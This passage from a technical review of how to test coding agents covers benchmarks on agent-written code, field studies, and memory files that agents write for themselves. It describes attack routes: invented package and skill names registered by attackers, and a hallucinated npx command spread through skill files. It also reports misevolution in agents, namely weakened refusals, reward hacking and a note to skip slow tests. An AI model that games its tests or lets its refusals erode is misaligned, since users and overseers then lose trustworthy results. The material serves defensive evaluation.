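The studies also constructed their tasks differently. CodeThread's second task always depends on the code from the first, while 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain were functionally independent of the earlier changes. Including those independent tasks could dilute any measured harm. But in an exploratory analysis, Pan and colleagues found that agents were more likely to succeed only on their own code when their earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed.

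Step 3 of CodeThread may make agent code look worse than it is, because it discards any agent version that solves the benchmark's problem early, and such versions are arguably among the best an agent writes. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may introduce selection bias. Only 704 of the 1,377 tasks remain in the published counts for GLM and 754 for MiniMax, but the counts don't separate early solutions from versions that broke existing tests. SWE-Maintain also excluded early solutions, but there were only ten, and removing them made little difference.

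SWE-Maintain also has a selection problem. Only 647 of its 1,996 pairs began with agent code that passed all the earlier tests, and these tasks were easier. Agents working on the developers' code succeeded in 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the rest. The comparison within this group is fair because both runs use the same task, but an agent's code is probably closest to the developers' code on work the agent handles well. The result shows that successful agent code caused no measurable harm over the next one or two changes. It provides little evidence about code that barely passes on harder tasks, or about harm that takes longer to appear.

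Some of the disagreement may also arise because two versions that pass the same tests can still behave differently on untested inputs. Patel and colleagues used a language model to classify how each agent version differed from the human one, and checked a sample of its labels by hand. Among pairs with different outcomes, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high when the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. In one TypeScript project, the agent's version added a "disabled" property to an option on the screen, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box, but the existing tests still passed. In the next task, the agent gave a new option the same property, and all nine tests failed because the dialog never appeared.

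SWE-Maintain contains a similar case in parse_crontab, a library for scheduling times. The first task was to make the code work in Python 3. The developers defined some missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for the first two tasks. Later code from the project's history relied on those names, and in the third task 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. So code that passed its tests sometimes caused later failures in this benchmark too. In 36 of the 619 pairs, agents succeeded only on the developers' code, and in 53 they succeeded only on their own.

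Code with a fault that no test has caught yet therefore counts as passing, but it may fail a later test. This explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. When Patel and colleagues had a language model trace the causes of 262 failures on agent code, it linked only 54 of them (20.6%) to a difference between the agent's first version and the human one, and most of the others remain unexplained.

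The studies agree that standard measures of untidy code, such as length and complexity, did not predict when an agent's earlier change would make the next task fail. A developer therefore can't replace these tests with a program that checks coding style.

### Chained tests

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write programs from scratch and then extend them repeatedly. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages, or checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. It then adds support for two more languages, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections and finally another three languages. An agent that designs the first version around Python alone will have to rewrite much of it later.

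The agent receives a description of what the program should do, but no instructions about its internal design. It writes the code, and hidden tests score it. The tester then starts a fresh session with the next description and the files the agent left behind. The tests accumulate, so a solution passes under the strict score only if it also meets every earlier requirement.

The researchers tested 15 models, and none completed a whole problem. GPT 5.5 had the highest strict score, passing 14.8% of checkpoints. Without the tests from earlier checkpoints, its score was 28.1%. It passed the core tests, which cover only what the description explicitly mentions or shows, at 66.8% of checkpoints.

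A strict score would fall from one checkpoint to the next even if the agent's work got no worse. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of meeting each new set of requirements and never repairs a mistake. After five checkpoints, the chance that everything works is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The core tests are more informative because they don't include earlier requirements. Success on them fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. But later checkpoints may be harder, and SlopCodeBench has no human-written versions of the programs for comparison.

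*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark also known as EvoClaw, tests coding agents on 98 development goals from seven open-source projects. Agents attempted each goal separately, starting from the official code, and also in a continuous stream where their own changes accumulated. Scores were above 80% on the separate tasks, but the best score in the stream was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

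The score combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision is, roughly, the share of its effects on test results that are improvements:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1).

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. If an agent makes 8 of 10 required tests pass but breaks 19 others, its recall is 80%, its precision is 9/28, or 32%, and its score is 46%. In the streams, recall accumulated at a nearly steady rate while precision levelled off. The agents could still add features but could not stop breakages from building up.

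The loss in SWE-Milestone is much larger than in SWE-Maintain, perhaps because the work is longer. Each SWE-Milestone project has between 9 and 23 goals, which need 570 lines of code on average. SWE-Maintain has three tasks per sequence, and the developers' typical change was 17 lines. Other chained tests also show a decline. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) linked 304 problem reports from 54 Python projects and found that performance dropped by up to 70% as chains grew longer. *EvoWeb* (2026) applies the same approach to web applications that agents build and then must keep developing.

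Agents may also read less of a project's existing code as they complete more tasks. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3. Agents' reuse of their own earlier functions fell by 8 to 24 points between the second task and the last, even though the instructions kept listing those functions. At the first task, agents read 76–91% of the project's existing code that they were meant to reuse, but by the last task they read only 16–51%. This is one way a project could end up with several functions for the same job.

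### Measuring decline in the code itself

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code at each checkpoint, whether or not it worked. Their first measure, structural erosion, captures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent routes through a function and rises with every added branch. Each function *f* has a complexity mass,

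mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*),

and

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions).

In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function over eight checkpoints. The function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its CC rose from 13 to 92, so its mass went from about 80 to about 1,425. If all the other functions were simple and had a combined mass of 475, the program's final erosion would be 1,425/1,900, or 75%.

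The second measure is

verbosity = (lines that are wasteful or duplicated) / (all lines of code).

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both. A line counts as wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns, and a line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. If a 1,000-line program has 300 wasteful lines and 200 duplicated lines, and 100 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is 400/1,000, or 40%.

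Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. For comparison, the researchers applied the same measures to 473 Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each one's history. The human code came out better on both levels and growth:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
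| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The levels are easier to compare than the rates, because a step for an agent is a whole new set of requirements, while a step for a repository is the interval between two sampled commits. The repositories were also established projects, while the agents wrote new programs under instructions that mentioned only correctness. No people wrote solutions to the same 36 problems. The list of wasteful patterns may also be biased against agents, because the researchers based it partly on habits they had seen in agents' code. But the erosion measure doesn't use those patterns, so the choice of patterns is unlikely to explain a twofold difference in erosion. The gap also varies by model, and GPT 5.5 averaged 0.49 for erosion and 0.32 for verbosity.

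One prompt improved the code at the start by telling agents to avoid overgrown functions, needless checks and other common faults. With GPT 5.5, it cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the code generally kept getting worse at about the same rate as without it, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. A developer who checked only the first version of a program could easily conclude that the prompt had solved the problem. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first and last checkpoints. GPT 5.5 also passed fewer checkpoints with the prompt, with a strict score of 9.2% instead of 14.8%.

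Erosion barely predicts whether the next change will work. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was –0.018. Its correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.167, so eroded code may be slightly more expensive to extend. In the paired tests, static measures of the earlier code also failed to predict trouble. Erosion may still matter to people who read the code, but none of these studies tested people working on it.

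### Choosing a design

To find out whether agent-written code makes a particular model perform worse, a developer needs a paired test. The test should include both code that passes its tests and code with inherited failures, because their effects seem to differ. The developer should also run some tasks twice from identical code to measure how much results vary by chance. A developer worried about a predecessor's or competitor's code can start from that code instead. SWE-Maintain doesn't cover this case, because each system built only on its own changes.

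A paired test with one or two steps can't measure whether a model will keep a project working through months of changes. That requires a chained test, with separate scores for the new task and for everything built so far. If only the second score falls, the agent is probably leaving old failures unrepaired. If both fall, later tasks may be harder or the inherited code may be hindering the agent.

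The developer can tell those two explanations apart by combining the designs. At several points in the chain, the agent repeats the task, starting from the human developers' code. Pan and colleagues recommend adding such runs to existing chained benchmarks. The method needs a human-written history of the same project, so it suits SWE-Milestone but not programs that agents write from scratch.

*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tests more narrowly whether an agent copies the patterns in the code around it. In 960 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, it varies which examples a repository contains and records which pattern the agent follows. This measures the agent's choice of pattern. To also find out whether that choice does any harm, a developer has to add a later task that depends on it.

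Cost should rarely be a reason to skip these tests before a major release. A full run of SWE-Milestone costs about $500 with a model such as Claude Opus 4.5, and SlopCodeBench cost $296 with GPT 5.5. Published scores are a poor substitute because they change a lot from one model to the next. On SWE-Milestone, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 25.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 36.3% with the same coding system. A developer should therefore test the model it plans to release, in the coding system that customers will use.

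## Checking the test results against real software projects

In real projects, there is usually a reviewer who can reject an agent's code and a colleague who can repair it later, but benchmarks such as SWE-Maintain keep whatever the agent writes. Three field studies from 2026 followed agent-written code after it entered public repositories. All three used AIDev, a dataset that links pull requests on GitHub to the coding agents behind them, so their results aren't independent. The code dates from December 2024 to July 2025, when these agents were new.

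### What happens to agent code after merging

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 agent-created files with 508 human-created files from the same 100 repositories. The study tracked later commits to each file for at least six months. In the first month the agents' files received about half as many commits, but the gap narrowed from the fourth month. In total, agent files received 1,543 commits and human files received 1,695, or about 3.0 and 3.3 per file.

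Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the commits to agent files and 16.8% of those to human files. The agents' code may have had fewer bugs, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and that some of the files may get little use. People may also have chosen to write the most important files themselves.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. One measure was the share of merged changes that projects later reverted, or undid. This was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had rates between 10.5% and 12.5%, close enough to the human rate that the differences could be chance.

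Agents also differed widely in how often their code contained risky patterns, such as a password written into the code. At least one such pattern appeared in 2.9% of all agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, but the rate for individual agents ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's typical pull request was at least five times as long as any other group's, so it had more room for a risky pattern. The combined figure mostly reflects Codex, which supplied 59% of the agents' pull requests in this analysis. An average for "AI-written code" is therefore a poor guide to any one product. Models also differed widely in the paired tests.

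Some of these differences may come from the projects and tasks rather than the agents. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the 810 repositories that supplied the human pull requests, so Codex may have a low revert rate partly because of the projects people used it on.

The field results look better for agents than the benchmark results, but the two are compatible. Projects in Kraishan's data had merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 76% of people's, 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. Merged Copilot code can therefore be reverted about as often as merged human code even if Copilot's unreviewed work is worse. The field studies also measured what happened to the code, while the paired tests measured whether the next agent succeeded when working on it.

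Some evidence from real projects supports SlopCodeBench's finding of growing complexity. Sawada and colleagues cite an earlier study by He and colleagues of projects that adopted Cursor, in which code complexity rose by 41% and warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30%.

### How the same code can look longer-lived or shorter-lived

The longer agent-written code stays in a repository, the more chances later agents have to read and copy it. Published studies disagree about whether it lasts longer than code written by humans. To find out why, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed one set of code in many ways. The study recorded when someone first changed or deleted each of 644,177 lines from merged pull requests in 215 repositories, up to the end of 2025.

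The study compared agent and human code using a hazard ratio. This is the rate at which agent lines that haven't yet been changed get changed, divided by the same rate for human lines. If 12 in 10,000 of these agent lines and 10 in 10,000 of these human lines change on a given day, the ratio for that day is 1.2. A ratio below 1 means agent code lasts longer.

For Devin, the ratio was 0.90 when every line counted equally, 1.19 when every pull request did, and 1.56 when every hunk (a block of consecutive added lines) did. So the same code appeared to last longer than human code by the first measure, but not as long by the other two.

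Most of the reversal comes from one pull request with 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the study. Only 4.8% of those lines changed. Devin's five largest pull requests together held 50.2% of its lines, of which 5.5% changed, compared with 37.5% of the lines in its other 407. The overall share of Devin's lines that changed was therefore

0.502 × 5.5% + 0.498 × 37.5% ≈ 21.4%.

The share for human code was 25.0%, so Devin's code looks longer-lived. But when each pull request has the same weight, the five largest of the 412 hardly affect the result, and the frequent changes to the other 407 make Devin's code look shorter-lived.

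Both methods are valid, but counting lines describes all of Devin's code, while counting pull requests describes a typical contribution. The line count may mislead a tester who wants to know what an agent will find in an ordinary repository, because so many of the lines are in a single project.

The evidence for any difference is also weak. Lines in the same repository often change together, so they give much less information than the same number of independent lines. After allowing for this, the 95% confidence interval for the line-based ratio runs from 0.43 to 1.89, and only the hunk-based ratio differs clearly from 1. Rahman and colleagues found no clear difference between Devin's code and human code within the same repositories, but only 31 repositories had both, so the comparison could have missed a difference smaller than threefold.

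The result for the other four agents was more consistent. As a group, their code had a ratio below 1 in 42 of 44 versions of the analysis, mainly because of Copilot.

It is also unclear whether agent code needs more bug fixes than human code. Rahman and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the later commits fixed a defect, for both agent and human code. Xia and Miller had earlier found that agent code received such fixes at 1.49 times the human rate. When Rahman and colleagues applied that study's method to their own data, the ratio was 0.68 if keyword rules identified the fixes and 1.37 if language models did. Neither result was statistically significant.

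### Who makes the later changes

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people made 1,816 (87.7%) of the 2,070 later commits that changed agent-written lines. The human share is still 83.7% if commits that name an agent as co-author count as the agent's work. Sawada and colleagues found a similar pattern for whole files, where agents made 16.8% of the later commits to files that agents had created. So in these projects, it was not yet usual for agents to build on code written by agents.

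This limits what the chained tests can predict for such projects, because a person usually made the next change and could fix a failure before another agent inherited it.

Agents were more active soon after a merge, opening 25.5% of the follow-up pull requests that changed Devin's code within 30 days. When agents changed agent-written code, they nearly always changed their own. Devin made 85 of the 88 agent commits that changed its code, and Copilot made most of those that changed Copilot's. SWE-Maintain's design, in which each system builds on its own earlier work, therefore fits the most common form of the loop in this data.

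The figures probably understate how much agents build on agent code, partly because some agent-written commits aren't labeled as such. The figures also exclude cases where an agent calls an older agent's function from a new file, because the old lines don't change.

Kraishan warns that results from popular public repositories may not transfer to private codebases. Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code, which suggests that agents there also make most of the changes to earlier agent code, although the figure doesn't measure this directly. A company that allows agents only on minor tasks could be closer to the public projects, or have agents changing agent-written code even less often.

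Developers can check their own repositories by finding commits that change lines labelled as an agent's, then calculating what share of those commits also carry an agent's label. A paired test covers the usual situation fairly well if the share is 10%, but long chained tests become much more important if it is 80%. Missing labels would make the share look too low.

### When an invented package becomes real

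A model's mistake can also become part of the world through software packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. This is fairly harmless at first because the installation fails. But anyone can register most unused names, and once someone registers the recommended name, the same command installs whatever they have published.

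This resembles the Soundslice case, in which users acted on ChatGPT's false claim and the company then made it true, but whoever registers an invented package name may intend harm.

The standard measurement comes from a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, which generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Churilov (2026) reports in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that invented names made up 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open-source ones. The 2025 study found 205,474 different invented names.

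Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They invented packages at rates of 3.6% to 5.0%, so the best new model roughly matched the best one in the earlier study, at 3.59%. That range includes DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five with openly available weights. Smaller models can still do far worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. Adding retrieval cut this to 11.5%.

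All five models Churilov tested invented 104 of the same package names, perhaps because they had learned from similar text. A new package with one of these names could therefore affect users of several companies' models.

Of the 2,282 names that Churilov confirmed as invented, 25 (1.1%) had been registered as real packages about six months later. At least one contained malware. Most of the others have not been inspected, and some people register such names to keep attackers from using them. The list of 104 shared names had become public by accident, but only one was registered, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. The comparison was too small to rule out a moderate effect of publication.

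A rough calculation shows what this means for a finished model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of answers with at least one invented name, 3.4%. If 1.1% of those names become real within six months, and the model uses them as often as the others, then

3.4% × 1.1% ≈ 0.04%,

or about 4 in 10,000 answers to similar prompts would name a package that did not exist at the time of testing but does now. These models answered without looking anything up, so an agent that checks the registry first could do better.

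Changes to the package registries also make the test harder to score. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used package lists from 2025, so they counted 161 names as invented although the packages already existed when the models named them. Checking only the live registries in November 2026 would have caused the opposite error, counting the 25 newly registered names as correct. The revised study compares each package's creation date with the date of the model's answer.

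### A false name copied through skill files

An invented name can also spread before anyone registers it. A skill file contains instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, such as updating old code. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, published by the security company Aikido, traces one invented name to a single commit from October 2025. The commit added 47 machine-written skills to a public repository, and at least two of them included instructions to run "react-codeshift", a package that did not exist. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

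By 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained the instruction. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package, so nobody could use it for an attack, and tracked the downloads. The package got about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automatic scanners and copying services collect new packages. It got 12 more over the next five days, when an unused package would normally get none. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the skill files. This is plausible, but download counts don't show who downloaded the package.

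A single mistake spread across the 237 repositories. Most were forks, which are complete copies of a repository, and one user had put the file in more than 30 of their own projects. Eriksen found no major project among them. People probably did most of the copying, but the copies gave agents more places to pick up the error.

Agents can also hallucinate the skills themselves. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo et al., 2026) reports that agents asked to recommend a skill frequently name one that is in no registry. If someone later publishes a skill under that name, the agent could load a stranger's instructions.

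An ordinary test before release can easily miss these problems. If the test uses a saved copy of the registry, installing an invented package fails, and the error may lead the agent to choose a real one. Once a package with that name exists, the installation succeeds and the agent sees no error. To recreate this later situation safely, a tester can set up a private registry and add harmless packages under names the model has invented, then check whether the agent looks into a package before installing it. The tester should then repeat the task with the name in a skill file, because an agent that checks its own guesses may still trust a written instruction.

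## Testing memory and instruction files that agents write for themselves

An agent trusts some instructions that it wrote itself, so it can save a mistake as an instruction and follow it in the next session. The risk depends on what the agent saves, who checks it and how the next session loads it.

### What Claude Code writes and who checks it

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses two kinds of file to carry knowledge from one session to the next, according to its documentation. CLAUDE.md is an instruction file that people usually write, although the /init command has Claude read the codebase and draft one. "Auto memory" is a set of notes that Claude writes for itself as it works, and it is on by default in local sessions.

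Claude decides what is worth saving. Its notes cover the user's role, preferences and corrections, current work and decisions, and where to find outside information. It is supposed to skip anything it could work out from the code, including debugging fixes. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic listed debugging insights as one use of auto memory. The rules for what enters memory can change between versions of a product, so an old test result may no longer apply.

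At the start of every session, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md and the first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file called MEMORY.md. The detailed notes are in separate files that Claude opens as needed. If the index gets too long, Claude Code prompts Claude to rewrite it, because anything past the limit won't load in the next session.

Teams share CLAUDE.md through version control, so colleagues can review changes to it as they would any other project change. Auto memory stays on one machine, and reviewing it is optional. When a message such as "Saved 2 memories" appears, the user can open the notes to edit or delete them. Anthropic provides a command that checks instruction files for contradictions and references to missing files, but the command doesn't cover auto memory by default.

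Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but notes stay until the user or Claude changes them. A wrong note can therefore outlast the transcript that would show where it came from.

### Losing detail through rewriting

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe an agent whose memory collapsed in a single step. The agent was working on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email, and its model rewrote the whole memory after each task. By step 60 the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

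Zhang and colleagues' system, ACE, stores each lesson as a separate entry. A model proposes additions and ordinary code merges them into the memory, so no single rewrite can erase the rest of the memory. The agent completed 67.3% of AppWorld's standard tasks using ACE without these incremental updates and 76.2% using the full system. Most of the benefit of memory in this test depended on how the system updated it.

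Claude Code's separate notes are closer to the second design, but Claude still has to rewrite the index when it reaches its limit. A tester can fill the index almost to the limit, include 20 facts that later tasks will require, and count how many Claude can still find after it shortens the index.

### Copying earlier errors

A memory can also preserve its contents perfectly and do harm because some of them are wrong. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that stored past tasks with their outputs and retrieved the most similar ones as examples. One agent answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified types of network attack. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. All the agents started with 100 to 180 examples and then followed one of four rules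 for adding more:

| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, even if the stored output was wrong. As the memory grows, close matches become more common, and the agent stores its copied errors as new examples.

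Having a model approve each result helped the hospital agent a lot, but the driving agent still did worse than with no additions. The strictest rule worked best for all three agents, but it relied on an answer key, which a deployed agent doesn't have. The last row therefore shows what near-perfect review could achieve.

### Errors that return after someone deletes them

Deleting a wrong note may not remove its influence. Suppose an agent writes a note that a shop's price filter doesn't work, and therefore sorts products by hand. After a person deletes the note, the agent looks through its session records for lessons, sees that it always sorted by hand, and writes the same rule again.

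Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They ran three openly available models through ten rounds of 50 tasks in simulated households, online shopping and elementary science. After each round, they froze the memory and tested the agents on separate tasks.

To look for inherited errors, Wang and colleagues flagged a note if agents succeeded less often in sessions that retrieved it. In most of the six settings examined, notes descended from a flagged note were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve certain notes mainly for difficult tasks, which would make good notes look harmful. Wang and colleagues accept that they can't establish from these data that one note inherited its error from another. Such inheritance is plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated it directly.

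Their comparison of storing and discarding guidance is better evidence. Both versions of the agent kept records of past sessions and could use them to write guidance for the current task. One version stored that guidance for later tasks, and the other discarded it after use. Discarding it raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on household tasks and from 34.0% to 46.3% on shopping tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next gained less, rising from 92.7% to 96.0% on household tasks and from 47.3% to 54.0% on shopping tasks.

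Claude Code does nearly the reverse, keeping the lessons and eventually deleting the transcripts. The result may not carry over, because a note such as "this user prefers short replies" is quite different from a strategy for finding a mug in a simulated kitchen. But it is still a good reason to test the design, particularly with a small or cheap model.

Screening had mixed effects. When GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before storage, Qwen's success rate on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved lessons to the version that normally discarded lessons lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Wang and colleagues had no data for estimating the uncertainty of these figures.

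### Weaker refusals and learned shortcuts

A note can be accurate and still make an agent behave worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses the term misevolution for harmful changes in agents that alter their own model, memory, tools or workflow. It reports "safety alignment decay", in which an agent's safety training becomes less effective, and reward hacking during use, in which an agent pursues a good score at the expense of what the user wanted. Misevolution occurred even in agents built on leading models of the time, and better prompts only partly prevented it.

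One plausible reason for weaker refusals is that a memory of successful tasks contains many examples of doing what the user asked and few of declining. Shortcuts could spread in a similar way. A coding agent might note that it finishes sooner when it skips the slow tests. Because the note is true, a reviewer looking only for false statements would leave it in place.

Safety tests that start with an empty memory measure how an agent behaves in its first session. To test later sessions, a developer can let the agent work for 50 sessions, freeze its memory, and make two copies, one with the memory and one without. The developer then gives both copies the same harmful requests and the same tasks with a tempting shortcut. If the copy with the memory refuses less often, over enough requests to rule out chance, the memory is the cause.

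### Whether instruction files help

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) compared model-written instruction files, human-written ones and no file at all in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 less popular projects whose developers had already added instruction files. Four combinations of model and coding tool each attempted every task once without a file and once with a file that the same model had drafted using the tool's recommended command. The researchers also tested the developers' own files on the 138 tasks, and judged that people had likely written or edited these files.

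Compared with having no file, model-written files lowered average success by 0.5% on the well-known projects and by 2% on the others, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The developers' files beat the model-written ones with a *p*-value of 0.038, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if the two kinds were equally good. But this was one of four comparisons, and if they were independent, chance alone would produce at least one *p*-value this low about 14% of the time, so the advantage of human-written files needs confirmation.

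The effect on cost was clearer. Model-written context files made tasks 20% more expensive on the well-known projects and 23% on the others, because the agents explored more files and ran more tests. The codebase overviews in the context files didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study that found savings in time and tokens, so the extra cost may depend on the agent and the context file.

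The agents generally followed their instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents that follow useful instructions this reliably would probably follow mistaken ones too, though Gloaguen and colleagues didn't plant any.

Each model drafted its file from the current codebase just before use, so the experiment tests only first drafts. It doesn't show what the file would look like after the agent had edited it over 50 sessions.

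### How much a good memory can add

The same studies also show large benefits. ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on the AppWorld benchmark from 42.4% to 57.2% without access to the correct answers. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, it raised accuracy from 75.2% to 90.2%. Across Wang and colleagues' nine combinations of model and benchmark, the average success rate was about 41% for a basic agent without memory, 49% with stored lessons, 54% with stored records of past sessions, and 60% with records and temporary guidance.

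Stored lessons were usually worse than raw records, but on average they were better than no memory. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare ACE with a memory of raw records, so their results don't conflict with the finding that raw records usually work better. A developer who found errors in an agent's notes could easily make the product worse by switching memory off altogether.

How well self-written memory works depends largely on whether the agent can tell when it has succeeded. In AppWorld, the agent's code either runs or fails, which gives it something reliable to learn from. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without memory. With ACE, accuracy rose to 76.7% when ACE learned from the correct answers as it went along, but fell to 67.3% without them. A coding agent in a project with a thorough test suite has better feedback than one that writes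 reports nobody checks, so a memory test on the first is weak evidence about the second.

Memory can also remain useful with some bad entries. Zhang and colleagues added harmful advice to ACE's memory during training on the financial task, where the correct answers were available. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful advice and 76.1% when they added it at every fifth step, compared with 70.7% without memory. Accuracy fell below the no-memory level, to 66.7%, only when they added harmful advice at every step.

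### When one wrong note becomes eleven

Whether a wrong note spreads depends on how often it is copied and how often it is deleted. All the numbers in this example are invented. In each session, a wrong note has a probability *c* of deletion and a probability *r* of leading the agent to write a new note with the same error. On average, each session therefore multiplies the number of wrong notes by

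1 + *r* − *c*.

If *r* is 0.10 and *c* is 0.05, the factor is 1.05, and the expected number of wrong notes grows from 1 to about 11.5 after 50 sessions (1.05⁵⁰). If *c* is 0.15 instead, the factor is 0.95, and the expected number falls to about 0.08. As with repeated retraining, a small change in one rate can determine whether a disturbance grows or dies out.

Runs vary widely around the average of 11. If a note is never both copied and deleted in the same session, about 48% of runs would have no wrong notes left after 50 sessions, and the rest would average about 22. A developer who ran the test once would have a nearly even chance of concluding that the error disappears by itself. With five independent runs, the chance that it disappears from all of them is under 3%.

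Suppose that *r* is 0.10 and *c* is 0.15, so old errors die out, but the agent adds a new kind of wrong note every five sessions on average. The number of wrong notes then settles at 0.2/(0.15 − 0.10) = 4, compared with 0.2/0.15, or about 1.3, without copying. Copying triples the number of wrong notes in this example, even though no single error can spread indefinitely.

To reduce *r*, a developer needs to know where copying happens. Wang and colleagues separate three steps: a session's record reflects the old error, the agent draws a new lesson that contains it, and the system stores that lesson. If the probabilities of these steps were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, *r* would be their product, 0.10. A filter that halved the last probability would lower *r* to 0.05. If *c* were also 0.05, the expected number of wrong notes would stop growing.

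Real rates won't stay constant. A note that the agent reads every day has more chances to be copied, and a user is more likely to notice an error that keeps causing trouble. The formula is most useful for deciding what to measure.

### Planting an error and following it

A developer can measure both rates by putting a known error into an agent's memory. Wang and colleagues did a small version of this. GPT-5.5 wrote matching pairs of skills, one correct and one wrong, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks with each kind and with none. It succeeded on 23% of tasks without skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with wrong ones. The harm from the wrong skills amounts to about one task out of 30, which could easily be chance. The experiment also kept the skills fixed, so it couldn't show whether the errors would spread. A fuller test would run as follows:

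1. Write a correct and a wrong version of the same note. The correct one might read "the date tests fail when the network is down", and the wrong one "the date tests are unreliable, so ignore them". The error should change the agent's behaviour visibly without causing real damage. Include some errors that the agent could discover during its work and some that it couldn't.
2. Make at least ten copies of a project with the same starting memory, and add the wrong note to each. Give every copy the same 50 tasks, each in a new session. Reset the code to a prepared state before each task so that only the memory carries over, unlike in the chained coding tests, where only the code does.
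3. After each session, save the memory files and record whether the agent read the planted note, acted on it, repeated it elsewhere or deleted it. Compare notes by meaning, because the agent may reword the error.
4. Every ten sessions, freeze the memory and run a separate set of tasks, including the refusal and shortcut tests. Don't let the agent save anything from these.
5. In some copies, delete the planted note by hand after session 25. In half of these, delete the old session records too. If the error comes back only where the records remain, they are the likely source.

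The tester should also check that the memory reaches the agent as intended. Claude Code, for example, leaves auto memory off by default in most sessions on a company's own servers, so an automated test there could run without any memory. The opposite mistake is to leave a file where the no-memory agent can find it. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* avoids this by removing AGENTS.md from the project in every condition and supplying its contents only through the route under test.

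To interpret the results, the tester compares the agents that manage their own memory and have the planted error with other versions of the same run:

| Comparison run | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|
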